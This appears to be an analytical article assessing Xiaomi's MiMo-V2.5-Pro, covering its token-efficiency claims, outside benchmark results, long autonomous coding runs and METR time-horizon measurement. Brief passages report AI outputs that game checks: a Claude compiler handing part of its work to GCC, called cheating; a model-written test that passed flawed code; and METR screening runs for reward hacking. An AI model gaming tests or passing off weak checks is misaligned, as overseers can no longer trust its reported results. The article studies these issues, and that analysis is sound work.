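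These scores probably cover the same tasks, which would make them easier to compare. The paper's overall scores for the three rivals leave out the 101 tasks with images and video, so they cover 199 of the 300 tasks. MiMo-V2.5-Pro can't take in images, and its score of 63.8% matches 127 out of 199 tasks. No whole number of tasks out of 300 gives that percentage.

| Model | Pass^3 | Tasks passed in all three attempts |
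|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.4% | 140 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 63.8% | 127 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.3% | 120 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.8% | 115 |

"Comparable" fairly describes GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which both scored slightly lower than MiMo-V2.5-Pro. With 199 tasks, the standard error of each score is about 3.4 percentage points, so a lead of seven tasks over GPT-5.4 doesn't mean much. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 13 tasks higher than MiMo-V2.5-Pro, and it seems reasonable that a better model might use more tokens.

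Dividing the tokens per trajectory by the Pass^3 score roughly adjusts for the difference in scores. The result is about 110,000 for MiMo-V2.5-Pro. For Opus, it is 166,000 if the model used 117,000 tokens per trajectory, the bottom of the implied range. The saving shrinks from 40% to 34%, so the difference in scores explains only a small part of it.

The implied token counts are also plausible. Ye and colleagues report that their whole evaluation used about 2.39 billion tokens, or between 155,000 and 216,000 per attempt, depending on whether the total includes some extra runs with tool failures. This average also includes the grader's tokens and the image and video tasks, so 117,000 to 175,000 would be unsurprising for the text tasks alone.

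### Reading counts as much as writing

Xiaomi's chart shows the average number of input and output tokens combined per trajectory. Nearly all of these tokens are input, because the harness resends the record at every call. In the Claw-Eval paper, 97% of the tokens were input. If MiMo-V2.5-Pro had the same proportion, it wrote about 2,300 of its 70,000 tokens, and writing twice as much would have raised its total by about 3%.

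*ClawMark*, a different office benchmark, shows how much this matters. *ClawMark* (2026) reports the tokens that the same three rivals used on 100 longer tasks:

| Model | Input tokens | Output tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 266.7 million | 2.02 million | 74.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 231.5 million | 2.93 million | 72.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 338.8 million | 1.77 million | 68.2 |

By Xiaomi's measure, Gemini is the least efficient of the three, using 45% more tokens than GPT-5.4. But Gemini wrote 40% fewer tokens than GPT-5.4, so someone who wants a model that reasons briefly would rank Gemini higher. *ClawMark* didn't test a MiMo model.

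A fairly small difference in the number of calls can produce a large difference in total tokens. Suppose each task starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions, and every call adds 1,000 tokens to the record. An agent that needs ten calls reads 2,000 tokens on the first, 3,000 on the second and so on, for a total of 65,000. An agent that needs seven calls reads 35,000, which is 46% fewer tokens with 30% fewer calls.

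Using fewer tokens is an advantage if both agents do the task equally well. MiMo-V2.5-Pro may have learned to finish tasks in fewer steps, or it could be reading smaller parts of files or asking for several things in one call. The token total doesn't show which of these explains the difference.

The models also divide text into tokens differently. If one model's tokenizer splits a document into 1,000 tokens and another's splits it into 1,200, the first model will seem 17% more efficient at reading it. This difference is probably too small to explain a gap of 40–60%, but it could explain part of it. Counting characters instead of tokens would avoid the problem.

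### Settings that change the count

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before they act. *WildClawBench* (Ding, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this setting on GPT-5.4. The benchmark is separate from Claw-Eval, despite the similar name, and its 60 tasks run in harnesses that people actually use, such as OpenClaw and Claude Code.

| GPT-5.4's reasoning setting | Cost per task | Score | Tasks that ran out of time |
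|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $0.33 | 50.4 | 4 |
| Medium | $0.56 | 52.6 | 7 |
| High | $0.81 | 45.0 | 15 |

The price per token was presumably the same in all three cases, so the higher cost means that the model used more tokens. GPT-5.4 cost about two and a half times as much at the high setting as at the low one, and it scored worse because it ran out of time more often. A company would therefore get a much more flattering result by comparing its model with GPT-5.4 at the high setting than at the low one. Xiaomi doesn't give the rivals' settings or say whether it followed Ye and colleagues, who used the default parameters for most things and turned reasoning on where they could.

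The harness can affect token use just as much. *Formal Skill* (2026) compares several harnesses on the same 75 tasks, including FairyClaw, which uses the paper's own method. With GPT-5.4, FairyClaw scored 0.746 and used 46,800 tokens per task. Moltis scored 0.744 and used 83,800, while Hermes got a similar score with about 97,000. FairyClaw therefore used 44% fewer tokens than Moltis and 52% fewer than Hermes with the same model. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, usage varied even more, from 51,200 to 169,300 tokens.

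The harness alone can therefore produce savings as large as Xiaomi's. The Claw-Eval paper avoids this problem by running every model in the same harness. If Xiaomi used that harness for all four models, its comparison is reasonably fair, though one harness may still suit some models better than others.

An agent can also use fewer tokens because it does less of the work. In *GenericAgent* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 53% fewer tokens in Claude Code than in OpenClaw on the SOP-Bench benchmark, but its accuracy fell from 100% to 85%. Xiaomi's comparison should therefore be read with the scores as well as the token counts, and MiMo's scores compare fairly well with those of two of the three rivals.

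### Office tasks and hours of coding

An average attempt in the Claw-Eval paper lasted 212 seconds. The compiler run took 73 times as long, and the video editor run nearly 200 times as long. The benchmark's 26 coding tasks are among the image and video tasks that MiMo-V2.5-Pro couldn't take, so its Claw-Eval score covers office work and consultations but no large programming projects.

A model that uses fewer tokens on short tasks may not use fewer on long ones. An agent that checks its work less will usually save tokens when sorting emails, but if it skips a test while writing a compiler, it could leave a bug that later takes fifty calls to find, and each call resends a long record. The token total for a long job also depends heavily on compaction, which hardly matters in a task of 70,000 tokens.

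Neither Xiaomi's model card nor the April announcement gives a token count for the compiler run, but the number of calls allows a rough estimate. If the model had an average of 100,000 tokens in its context at each call, it would have read about 67 million tokens over 672 calls. That equals about 960 trajectories of the length Xiaomi reports for Claw-Eval, and a single call would involve more tokens than an entire office task.

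At the 1,500 new tokens per call assumed earlier, only about a million of those 67 million tokens would be new. The rest would be repeats, which the machine can usually handle through the KV cache with much less compute than processing them again. The average context is a guess, and the total is proportional to it. With an average of 30,000 tokens, which a harness could achieve with frequent compaction, the total would be 20 million.

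Another model would have used fewer tokens than MiMo-V2.5-Pro if it had built the same compiler with 40% fewer calls, or with the same number of calls and a much smaller context. Nobody has published a comparison of models' token use on this task, so the Claw-Eval result is very weak evidence about which model would have needed the fewest tokens for it.

The claim was nevertheless being applied to coding by July. In the abstract of his ICML talk, Zhang gave the same saving of 40–60%, "at matched performance", followed by MiMo-V2.5-Pro's scores on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but he didn't mention Claw-Eval. Xiaomi may have measured tokens on those two benchmarks and found the same range, but the abstract has no token counts, and it seems more likely that someone attached an old percentage to different scores.

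Zhang's explanation of the saving is also partly wrong. He credits distillation, *multi-token prediction* and an architecture that needs a smaller cache. Multi-token prediction lets the model guess several tokens ahead, which Xiaomi says roughly triples its output speed. But a 1,000-token file still has 1,000 tokens if the model writes it three times as fast or stores it in a seventh of the memory. Only distillation could plausibly have reduced the number of tokens, by training the model to finish tasks in fewer steps.

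### Independent measurements

No outside group seems to have published MiMo-V2.5-Pro's token count alongside those of the three rivals. The best direct count is for its predecessor. *MiMo-V2-Pro* (2026), an assessment by the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, reports that the older model wrote 77 million tokens to complete the company's tests. That is 13% fewer than Kimi K2.5 (89 million) and 29% fewer than GLM-5 (109 million), two other Chinese models with similar scores.

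This mildly supports the idea that Xiaomi's models are economical, but it counts only output tokens. At the model's price of $3 per million output tokens, those 77 million tokens cost $231, about two-thirds of the tests' $348 total. The tests involved much more output relative to input than Claw-Eval does. The claim of 40–60% fewer tokens is mostly about input, so even the same count for all four models would be a poor check on it.

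Artificial Analysis' page on Xiaomi's newer model listed the number of output tokens as unavailable in November 2026, but token use can be estimated indirectly from cost per task. Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.5-Pro vs Claude Sonnet 4.6* gives an average cost of $0.05 per task for MiMo-V2.5-Pro and $2.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its maximum effort, about 50 times as much. Sonnet's average price per token is only about 11 times as high, at $2.30 per million compared with $0.20. Sonnet therefore seems to have used around four times as many tokens, though the true factor could be anywhere from three to six because the published figures are rounded.

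That would be a bigger saving than Xiaomi claimed, but the comparison isn't very fair. Sonnet isn't one of the three rivals, and its maximum setting is meant to use a lot of tokens to get a better answer. At that setting it scored 30 on the company's index, compared with MiMo's 26. Sonnet scored 25 with reasoning turned off and effort set to high, so that version would be a better match. The estimate also assumes that both models had the same mix of input, cached and output tokens, which they probably didn't.

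*WildClawBench* has the most useful independent comparison, because it includes all four models in the same harness. Its main results give costs, not tokens. On the 34 tasks that involve only text, they were:

| Model | Cost per task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.31 | 54.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.33 | 58.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.25 | 38.7 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | $0.24 | 48.1 |

MiMo-V2.5-Pro cost 82% less than Opus and scored somewhat lower. It cost only 27% less than GPT-5.4, which scored ten points higher, and almost the same as Gemini, which scored nine points lower.

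The last two results cast doubt on Xiaomi's claim. OpenAI and Google charged more per token than Xiaomi, so if MiMo-V2.5-Pro had also used about half as many tokens, it should have cost well under half as much as their models. Either it saved far fewer tokens on these tasks than Xiaomi claims, or less of its input came from a cache. The second explanation is possible, since Ding and colleagues suspect that a high rate of cached input partly explains the low cost of another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The token counts from these runs would show which explanation is right.

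The same tests suggest that MiMo-V2.5-Pro is cheaper to run than MiMo-V2-Pro. Across all 60 tasks, the cost per task fell from $0.44 to $0.21 while the score rose from 40.2 to 43.0. Xiaomi launched the new model at the old price but cut the price soon afterwards. If the test came before the cut, the lower cost points to fewer tokens or better use of the cache. If it came after, the cut alone could explain the difference. Cost also depends on the harness, since the older model cost $0.44 per task in OpenClaw but $0.15 in Claude Code, where it scored ten points lower.

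### Tokens, prices and costs

Xiaomi describes the best corner of its Claw-Eval chart as "higher score for lower cost", but the chart measures tokens. The cost of a task also depends on the price of each kind of token. Output tokens usually cost several times as much as input tokens, and cached input costs much less than new input.

Suppose one model reads 60,000 tokens and writes 10,000 in a task, while another reads 115,000 and writes 2,000. The first uses 40% fewer tokens in total. If both models cost $3 per million output tokens, and all their input comes from a cache at $0.10 per million, the first costs 3.6 cents and the second 1.75 cents. The first model would do better on Xiaomi's chart but cost about twice as much.

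Price has mattered at least as much as token use for anyone paying to run MiMo-V2.5-Pro. At release, it cost $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, with double rates for very long inputs. By June, Xiaomi had cut those prices to $0.435 and $0.87, a reduction of 57% for input and 71% for output. That cut would have saved a customer more than halving their token use at the original prices. Xiaomi later charged the same reduced prices for the successor, MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

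The model looks so cheap next to newer competitors mainly because its token prices are low. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Terra vs MiMo-V2.5-Pro* again gives $0.05 per task for MiMo, against $0.14 for GPT-5.6 Terra, a later OpenAI model, with reasoning turned off. With its reasoning at the maximum, Terra scored 42 on the index to MiMo's 26. A token count doesn't help a buyer much in deciding whether the better results are worth the money.

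For a long coding job, the discount for cached input can affect the cost more than anything else. In November, Artificial Analysis listed MiMo-V2.5-Pro at $0.35 per million input tokens and $0.70 per million output tokens, with a 99% discount for cached input. If the model wrote 500 tokens per call, the imagined compiler run with 67 million input tokens would cost about $24 without a cache, and about 80 cents if the 66 million repeated tokens came from the cache.

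At these prices, an output token costs 200 times as much as a cached input token, but Xiaomi's measure counts them equally. If a better harness halved the repeated reading, the model would process 33 million fewer tokens and the user would save about 12 cents. Writing 168,000 fewer output tokens would save the same amount but barely change the token total.

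## How does this compare with other long runs and with outside tests?

Anthropic had already published a much larger compiler, for C, when Xiaomi announced its own in April 2026. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote Anthropic's compiler in two weeks. Regehr later tested it with random programs.

### Anthropic's C compiler

All the agents ran Claude Opus 4.6. In nearly 2,000 sessions they read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, which cost just under $20,000. Their compiler has 100,000 lines of Rust and produces code for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It can build a bootable version of the Linux kernel, as well as the databases SQLite, PostgreSQL and Redis, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom. It also passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" suite. The Peking University project requires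 a compiler for only a small subset of C and one kind of processor.

Carlini ran each agent in a loop. In each session, the agent chose a job, such as making the compiler handle `if` statements, and created a small text file to claim it so that no other agent would do the same work. It then wrote the code, merged its changes with the other agents' and deleted the file. The loop then started a new session in a fresh container with no memory of the old one, so the agents depended on notes about their progress and failed approaches.

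Anthropic's project took two weeks, but no agent worked that long without starting afresh. Even if all 16 agents ran day and night, the average session lasted less than three hours. If Xiaomi's two coding runs were each a single session, both were longer than that average.

The loop worked well while there were hundreds of separate test failures to fix. But the Linux kernel is effectively a single test, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this with a script that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the selected files were fine. If it didn't, the script could recompile some of them with GCC and try again, until only the faulty ones remained. Different agents could then look for different bugs.

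Carlini put most of his effort into the agents' working environment and didn't direct their individual steps. He found good test suites, wrote scripts to check whether open-source programs compiled correctly, and added tests when he saw the agents make new kinds of mistakes. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so he set up stricter automatic testing of every change. He also added a fast test mode that ran only 1% or 10% of the tests, because an agent can't tell how much time has passed and might otherwise spend hours on testing.

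If the model had the course's tests and tutorial, it started with much of what Carlini had to build for his agents, so Xiaomi may not have needed anyone to do that work in April.

His report is also unusually clear about what went wrong:

- An x86 computer starts in an old 16-bit mode. Claude's code for this stage came to more than 60 kilobytes, but Linux allows only 32, so the compiler hands this part to GCC. Carlini calls that cheating.
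- The agents had only begun to write an assembler and a linker, and both still had bugs. The demonstration used GCC's.
- The compiler can't build every project.
- With all its optimisations on, it produces less efficient code than GCC does with all optimisations off.
- The Rust code is reasonable but well below what an expert would write.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, with limited success. The poor efficiency also matters for Xiaomi's result, because it shows that a compiler can pass nearly all its correctness tests and still produce slow programs.

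Anthropic released its compiler's source code, and Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, published a review within three weeks. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) describes him as generally impressed. Regehr's tests then found serious errors that the original tests had missed. Nobody outside Xiaomi can review or test MiMo's compiler like this.

| | MiMo's compiler | MiMo's video editor | Claude's C compiler |
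|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Translate SysY into Koopa IR and RISC-V | Build a video editor | Translate C for three kinds of processor |
| Time | 4.3 hours | 11.5 hours | Two weeks |
| Agents | Apparently one | Apparently one | 16, in nearly 2,000 sessions |
| Human involvement | A prompt, and possibly course materials | A few prompts | The goal, the harness, the agents' roles, and new tests throughout |
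| Check on the result | 233 course tests | A demonstration video | Standard test suites and real programs |
| Public code | No | No | Yes, with its history of changes |
| Public logs | No | No | None mentioned in Carlini's report |

### How unusual was Xiaomi's result?

Carlini had given every model in the Claude 4 series the same compiler project. The early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any big real project. Since SysY is much smaller than C, Opus 4.5 could quite possibly have passed the 233 course tests too. So by April 2026, writing a compiler that passes its tests was no longer new for a leading model.

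Xiaomi's run was more unusual for its price. The hypothetical run with 67 million input tokens would have cost about $70 at April prices without any discount for cached input, or less than 1% of Anthropic's bill. Xiaomi's program was much smaller, but a student could spend $70 on a course project. People could also download the model and run it themselves.

Two Chinese rivals also reported hours-long runs that spring, Moonshot AI with Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai with GLM-5.1. Z.ai subtitled its April announcement "Towards long-horizon tasks". Both models scored about the same as MiMo-V2.5-Pro in the outside tests of terminal work described below.

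Since then, building a whole program has become a common way to test a model. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) give an agent a finished program and its documentation, and ask it to write new source code that behaves the same way. Another agent generates the tests by running the original program on many inputs. This is harder than the compiler course in one respect, because the agent has to work out how to divide up the work without a tutorial. Yang and colleagues found that models tend to put everything in a single file, very unlike code written by people, and tests of the program's behavior can't detect that.

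*Spine* (2026) uses the FrontierSWE benchmark, which includes tasks at least as ambitious as writing a SysY compiler. One is to write the version-control program Git in the language Zig, and another is to build a PostgreSQL-compatible database server on top of SQLite. *Spine* runs each of its ten FrontierSWE tasks five times and reports the average and best scores, whereas Xiaomi gave only one score for its compiler.

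### Building web applications

The closest outside test to the video editor run is Vibe Code Bench, from the model-testing company Vals AI. A model gets an everyday-language description of a web application, less than a page long, and has up to five hours or 1,000 turns to build it. *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) gives the example of "Zeeter", a small social network where users can post short messages, follow each other and search. When the model finishes, another AI agent opens the application in a browser and tries its features by clicking and typing.

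The benchmark in the paper *Vibe Code Bench* has 100 descriptions, half of them hidden, and 964 sequences of actions to test. The score is the average share of those sequences that succeed.

MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 34.1% in version 1.1 of the test. The smaller MiMo-V2.5, which accepts images, scored 42.2%. Vals AI attributed the difference mainly to screenshots, which MiMo-V2.5 could use to find faults in its application, while the text-only Pro could see almost nothing of what it had built. In the paper's comparison of 16 leading models, the best scored 61.8%.

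This result is much less flattering than Xiaomi's demonstration. Individual applications may score above or below the 34% average, and the editor could easily have been one of the better ones, so one polished video is poor evidence of what a user would normally get.

The editor run may also have had a better chance of success because it was so much longer. It lasted 11.5 hours, while Vals AI allows five, and its 1,868 tool calls probably took well over Vals AI's limit of 1,000 turns. Fourteen models each built the Zeeter site in 56 to 264 actions. Their total was 1,681, fewer than MiMo-V2.5-Pro took to build one video editor. An editor is probably harder to build, and the extra steps could have gone into careful testing. But Vals AI also saw weaker models keep changing files until they ran out of time, and end up with an application that didn't work.

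In November 2026, Vals AI made the grading stricter by requiring every step of a sequence to succeed, instead of 90% of them. It says this lowered all scores. MiMo-V2.5-Pro isn't on the new list, but its successor scored 64.8%, an improvement of at least 30 points in about half a year. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 83.5% and took an average of 41 minutes per application.

### Terminal tasks and repairs

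Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) covers 89 jobs that an agent carries out by typing commands. In one, the agent must train a program that classifies reviews, keep it under 150 megabytes and reach 62% accuracy on hidden reviews. A model gets one attempt at each job and earns credit only if it passes every test for that job.

| Model | Score | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (leader in October 2026) | 87.6% | 6 min 23 s |
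| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.8% | 6 min 50 s |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 67.8% | 15 min 39 s |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 60.7% | 12 min 55 s |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 57.3% | 14 min 26 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 11 min 44 s |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.9% | 15 min 41 s |
| Kimi K2.6 | 53.6% | 15 min 32 s |

With 89 tasks, each score has a standard error of about five points, so the differences between MiMo-V2.5-Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 don't mean much. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was already available in April, scored considerably higher. It also used 36% fewer tokens per task than MiMo-V2.5-Pro, the opposite of what Xiaomi claimed for Claw-Eval.

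Vals AI's 57% for MiMo-V2.5-Pro is well below the scores Xiaomi reported on Terminal-Bench 2, which were 73% with MiMo Code and 68% with Claude Code. Xiaomi's figures could still be right, because Vals AI used a newer version of the tasks and a different harness, Terminus 2. The harness can change scores a lot. For example, GPT-5.5 scored 76% in Terminus 2 but 57% in Codex. Vals AI also set time limits, so a slow model may fail a task it could have finished with more time.

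Artificial Analysis has tested MiMo-V2.5-Pro on Terminal-Bench Hard, an older selection of terminal tasks. Design for Online's *Xiaomi*, a page that republishes Artificial Analysis' results, lists a score of 35.6%, a little over half the top score of 65.9% in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench Hard Benchmark*. The 35.6% is uncertain because Design for Online lists the same number for the model's overall index and doesn't mention whether reasoning was on.

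MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 43.0% on WildClawBench, placing seventh among the 19 models that Ding and colleagues tested, two places behind GLM-5.1, which scored 48.2%. The 60 tasks include 12 in programming, such as working out how to use an undocumented program from its source code, but the overall score also covers video editing, scheduling and web searches. No task may run longer than 20 minutes, less than a tenth of the time the compiler took. The score is therefore evidence of general skill with tools, but only weak evidence of whether the model can keep a large program in order for hours.

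Repeated attempts at software tasks are more useful for judging the compiler result. *SWE-Bench-Pro agent results*, a public leaderboard, gives each agent three attempts at each of 151 tasks. With Claude Code as its harness, MiMo-V2.5-Pro solved 44 tasks at least once but only 25 all three times. On the other 19, a single attempt could have succeeded or failed. The compiler could be a task that the model solves reliably or one that it solves only some of the time.

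Those results are also far below Xiaomi's own. Xiaomi reported 57% on SWE-Bench Pro for the same model and harness, but on the leaderboard the model solved only 29% of the tasks even with three attempts. The leaderboard uses 151 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, and those may be harder than average. Different time limits or settings could also explain some of the gap. Still, a twofold gap is large enough that Xiaomi's coding scores need outside confirmation.

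### Xiaomi's paper on interacting requirements

*When Requirements Interact* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including MiMo-V2.5-Pro, on changes to existing programs. Each of the 100 tasks has about ten requirements, and a decision that satisfies one can make another harder to satisfy. Compilers have similar problems. For instance, a change that makes a loop faster can corrupt the value that the next instruction needs.

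The pass rates ranged from 44% to 74%, and GPT-6 Astra scored highest. MiMo-V2.5-Pro therefore passed at least 44%, which is respectable for such tasks. But this isn't an outside test, because most of the authors work at Xiaomi, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro wrote and reviewed the tasks in Claude Code before the authors checked them by hand.

The task selection may even have put the model at a disadvantage. Cai and colleagues had MiMo models attempt the candidate tasks and kept those with both successes and failures. This removes tasks that the MiMo models always solve, but can keep tasks that another company's model always solves.

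The paper does show that Xiaomi trusted the model with substantial agent work of its own, since the pipeline produced 4,670 training tasks. It also includes an example of how an agent's own tests can mislead it. In one task, a program could copy a set of transactions and add signature B to the copy, but the original was supposed to keep only signature A. Qwen3.8-Max wrote the code and a test for it, and all 39 tests passed three times in a row. But its test moved transactions into an empty set. When the graders copied a whole set, the copy and the original shared the same transaction, so signature B appeared in both.

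Tests that an AI writes for others can fail in the same way. An automatic review of 3,067 candidate tasks found that 60% had tests that could accept a wrong solution.

### Repeating the compiler run

Nobody seems to have published an attempt to repeat the compiler run, even though the weights have been public since April. In November 2026, the cloud company GMI was still hosting the model, so an experimenter could rent access instead of running it on 16 processors. Ten runs like the imagined one would cost about $240, even without cached input.

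Reproducing the conditions is harder, because Xiaomi hasn't published the full prompt and the experimenter would have to write one. It would make sense to test two versions, one with only a description of the compiler and one with the course's tutorial and software library. Comparing the results would show how much of the achievement depends on the course dividing the work into small steps.

Results also depend on the harness. Ding and colleagues found that the predecessor, MiMo-V2-Pro, scored 30% in Claude Code and 48% in another harness, Hermes Agent. Claude Code is the obvious first choice because Xiaomi used it for the voltage regulator, but a failure there might be due more to the harness than to the model. Testing in a second harness would help to separate the two causes.

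The hidden suite may not be available, so the final score may have to come from new test programs. The experimenter would also need to decide in advance how long each run may last and what counts as human help, then publish every log, including those from failed runs.

One run that produced a perfect compiler would confirm that the released model can build one. If all ten runs with the same prompt and harness failed, we could say with 95% confidence that the success rate under those conditions is below about 26%. Even ten failures wouldn't prove that the April result was false, because Xiaomi could have had a better prompt, or a slightly different version of the model during the beta.

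## What does working unattended for hours show about autonomy?

People could still disagree about how autonomous the model was even if an outsider repeated the compiler run and got another perfect score, because "autonomous for hours" has several meanings. It can mean that a run took a long time, that a skilled person would have needed a long time for the same work, that nobody intervened, or that the model decided for itself what to do and how. A run can meet some of these criteria without meeting the others. For example, a program that checks a website every minute for a year runs for a long time without help, but its task is trivial and it doesn't decide what to do or how.

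Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's agents, uses "autonomy" roughly in the last two senses. It ranges from doing exactly what a person asks to deciding what to do and how, with little or no human involvement. Anthropic treats autonomy as a property of a whole deployment, because it also depends on how the user supervises the agent and how the product works. The same MiMo model would be much more autonomous in a harness that carries out every tool call automatically than in one that asks the user's permission each time.

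Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), whose framework Anthropic cites, define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. From lowest to highest, the user is an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the work, a consultant answers the agent's questions, an approver only permits or forbids certain actions, and an observer watches and can stop the run. The compiler and regulator runs seem to belong at the highest level, since Xiaomi says it let the model run autonomously and mentions no later instructions. The editor run may belong there too, but if someone typed new prompts after trying a half-finished version, that person was closer to a collaborator.

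The five levels don't cover how long or how difficult a task is, so the table rates the runs on all four meanings.

| Run | Wall-clock time | Difficulty in human time | Freedom from intervention | Freedom to choose goals and methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Long (4.3 hours) | Probably substantial, but nobody has timed an expert | Apparently high | No choice of goal, wide choice of design |
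| Video editor | Very long (11.5 hours) | Unknown | Unclear, because Xiaomi doesn't say when it gave the prompts | Some choice of features, wide choice of design |
| Regulator | Fairly short (about 1 hour) | Several days, by Xiaomi's estimate | Apparently high | No choice of goal, narrow choice of methods |

### Why the clock is a poor measure

In June 2026, Xiaomi offered selected customers a faster version of the same model for two weeks. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) reports a speed of over 1,000 tokens per second, about ten times the usual speed, at three times the price. Xiaomi stored the experts' parameters with less precision, so the processors had less data to move. It also added a small model that predicts a block of tokens at once for the large model to check. Xiaomi says the model's overall ability stayed about the same.

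The length of a run depends partly on how fast the model generates text. The compiler run lasted 258 minutes. Suppose the model spent 80% of that time, or 206 minutes, generating text, and the other 52 minutes running tests and other programs. If it generated text ten times as fast, that part would take 21 minutes and the whole run about 72. The model could make the same 672 tool calls and the same decisions, with just as little help, but the run would be reported as 1.2 hours of autonomous work instead of 4.3. If the model generated text at half the original speed, the figure would be 7.7 hours.

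The 80% is an assumption and may be too high. Xiaomi's figures imply a normal speed of about 100 tokens per second. At that speed, 206 minutes of generation would produce 1.2 million tokens, or roughly 1,800 per call, which is plausible if the model reasoned at length before most actions. If it wrote only 500 tokens per call, generation took about 56 minutes, and the faster version would shorten the run only to about three and a half hours.

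A run can also be long because the model isn't very good. Every mistake it makes and repairs adds time, so a model that wrote a correct compiler on the first attempt might finish within an hour. In Vals AI's test of building web applications, the leader in December 2026 averaged 41 minutes per application.

Still, 4.3 hours was unusual compared with how people were using agents a few months earlier. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked after a user's instruction before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. In early January 2026, only one in a thousand of these turns lasted longer than about 45 minutes. About three months before, that cutoff was 25 minutes. The compiler run was nearly six times as long as the 45-minute cutoff, and the editor run 15 times as long. But the study covers only interactive sessions, so it would miss jobs that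 a developer started from a script and left overnight.

The longest turns grew steadily, without jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users were gradually trusting the agent with bigger jobs, and that existing models could already handle more independence than users gave them. Xiaomi's April demonstration may therefore partly reflect the company's willingness to let a model run unattended for hours.

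### How METR measures difficulty

METR, an American nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it.

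METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They average about five years' experience and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, it records the task as two hours long, the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

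The agent then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times. METR searches the runs for reward hacking, has people check the suspicious ones, and corrects the scores. Finally, it fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. A simple version of such a curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1/2, whatever *k* is. METR chooses the curve that best fits the agent's actual successes and failures. For an invented model with *h* = 2 hours and *k* = 1, it gives:

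| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% |
| 20 hours | 9% |

This model's 80% horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Success rates also differ widely between tasks of the same length, which an average doesn't show. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

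In March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly a tenfold increase per year. By November 2026, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data, allowing for uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve the horizons. Long horizons are especially uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that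 the interval for the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models Xiaomi compared with its own in April, ran from 5 to 66 hours.

Better measurements are expensive because they require timing specialists on long tasks. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, timing two people on each of 50 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

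METR had not published a time horizon for any MiMo model by 8 May 2026, about two weeks after Xiaomi reported the compiler run. It had measured other Chinese models, including ones from DeepSeek, Qwen and Moonshot AI, and it says it sometimes skips notable releases because of limited capacity.

### Was the compiler a 4.3-hour task?

METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they would take a person, whereas 4.3 hours is how long the model took. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes an agent 4.3 hours could be much longer by that measure. The compiler is also one success at one task, while a time horizon summarises hundreds of attempts at many tasks.

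It is hard to estimate how long the compiler would take a person. Xiaomi's "several weeks" could mean only a week and a half of full-time work, since a student working ten hours a week would need six weeks for the 60 hours that csdiy.wiki lists. METR would time a professional who knows how compilers work but hasn't seen this project, and nobody seems to have done that.

METR's other results suggest that an expert would need well under 60 hours for the task, or that the task was unusually easy for an agent. The best public models reached a time horizon of only 27 hours in November, seven months after Xiaomi's run, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro was well behind the leaders on most outside tests even in April. A 60-hour horizon for MiMo-V2.5-Pro would therefore be very surprising.

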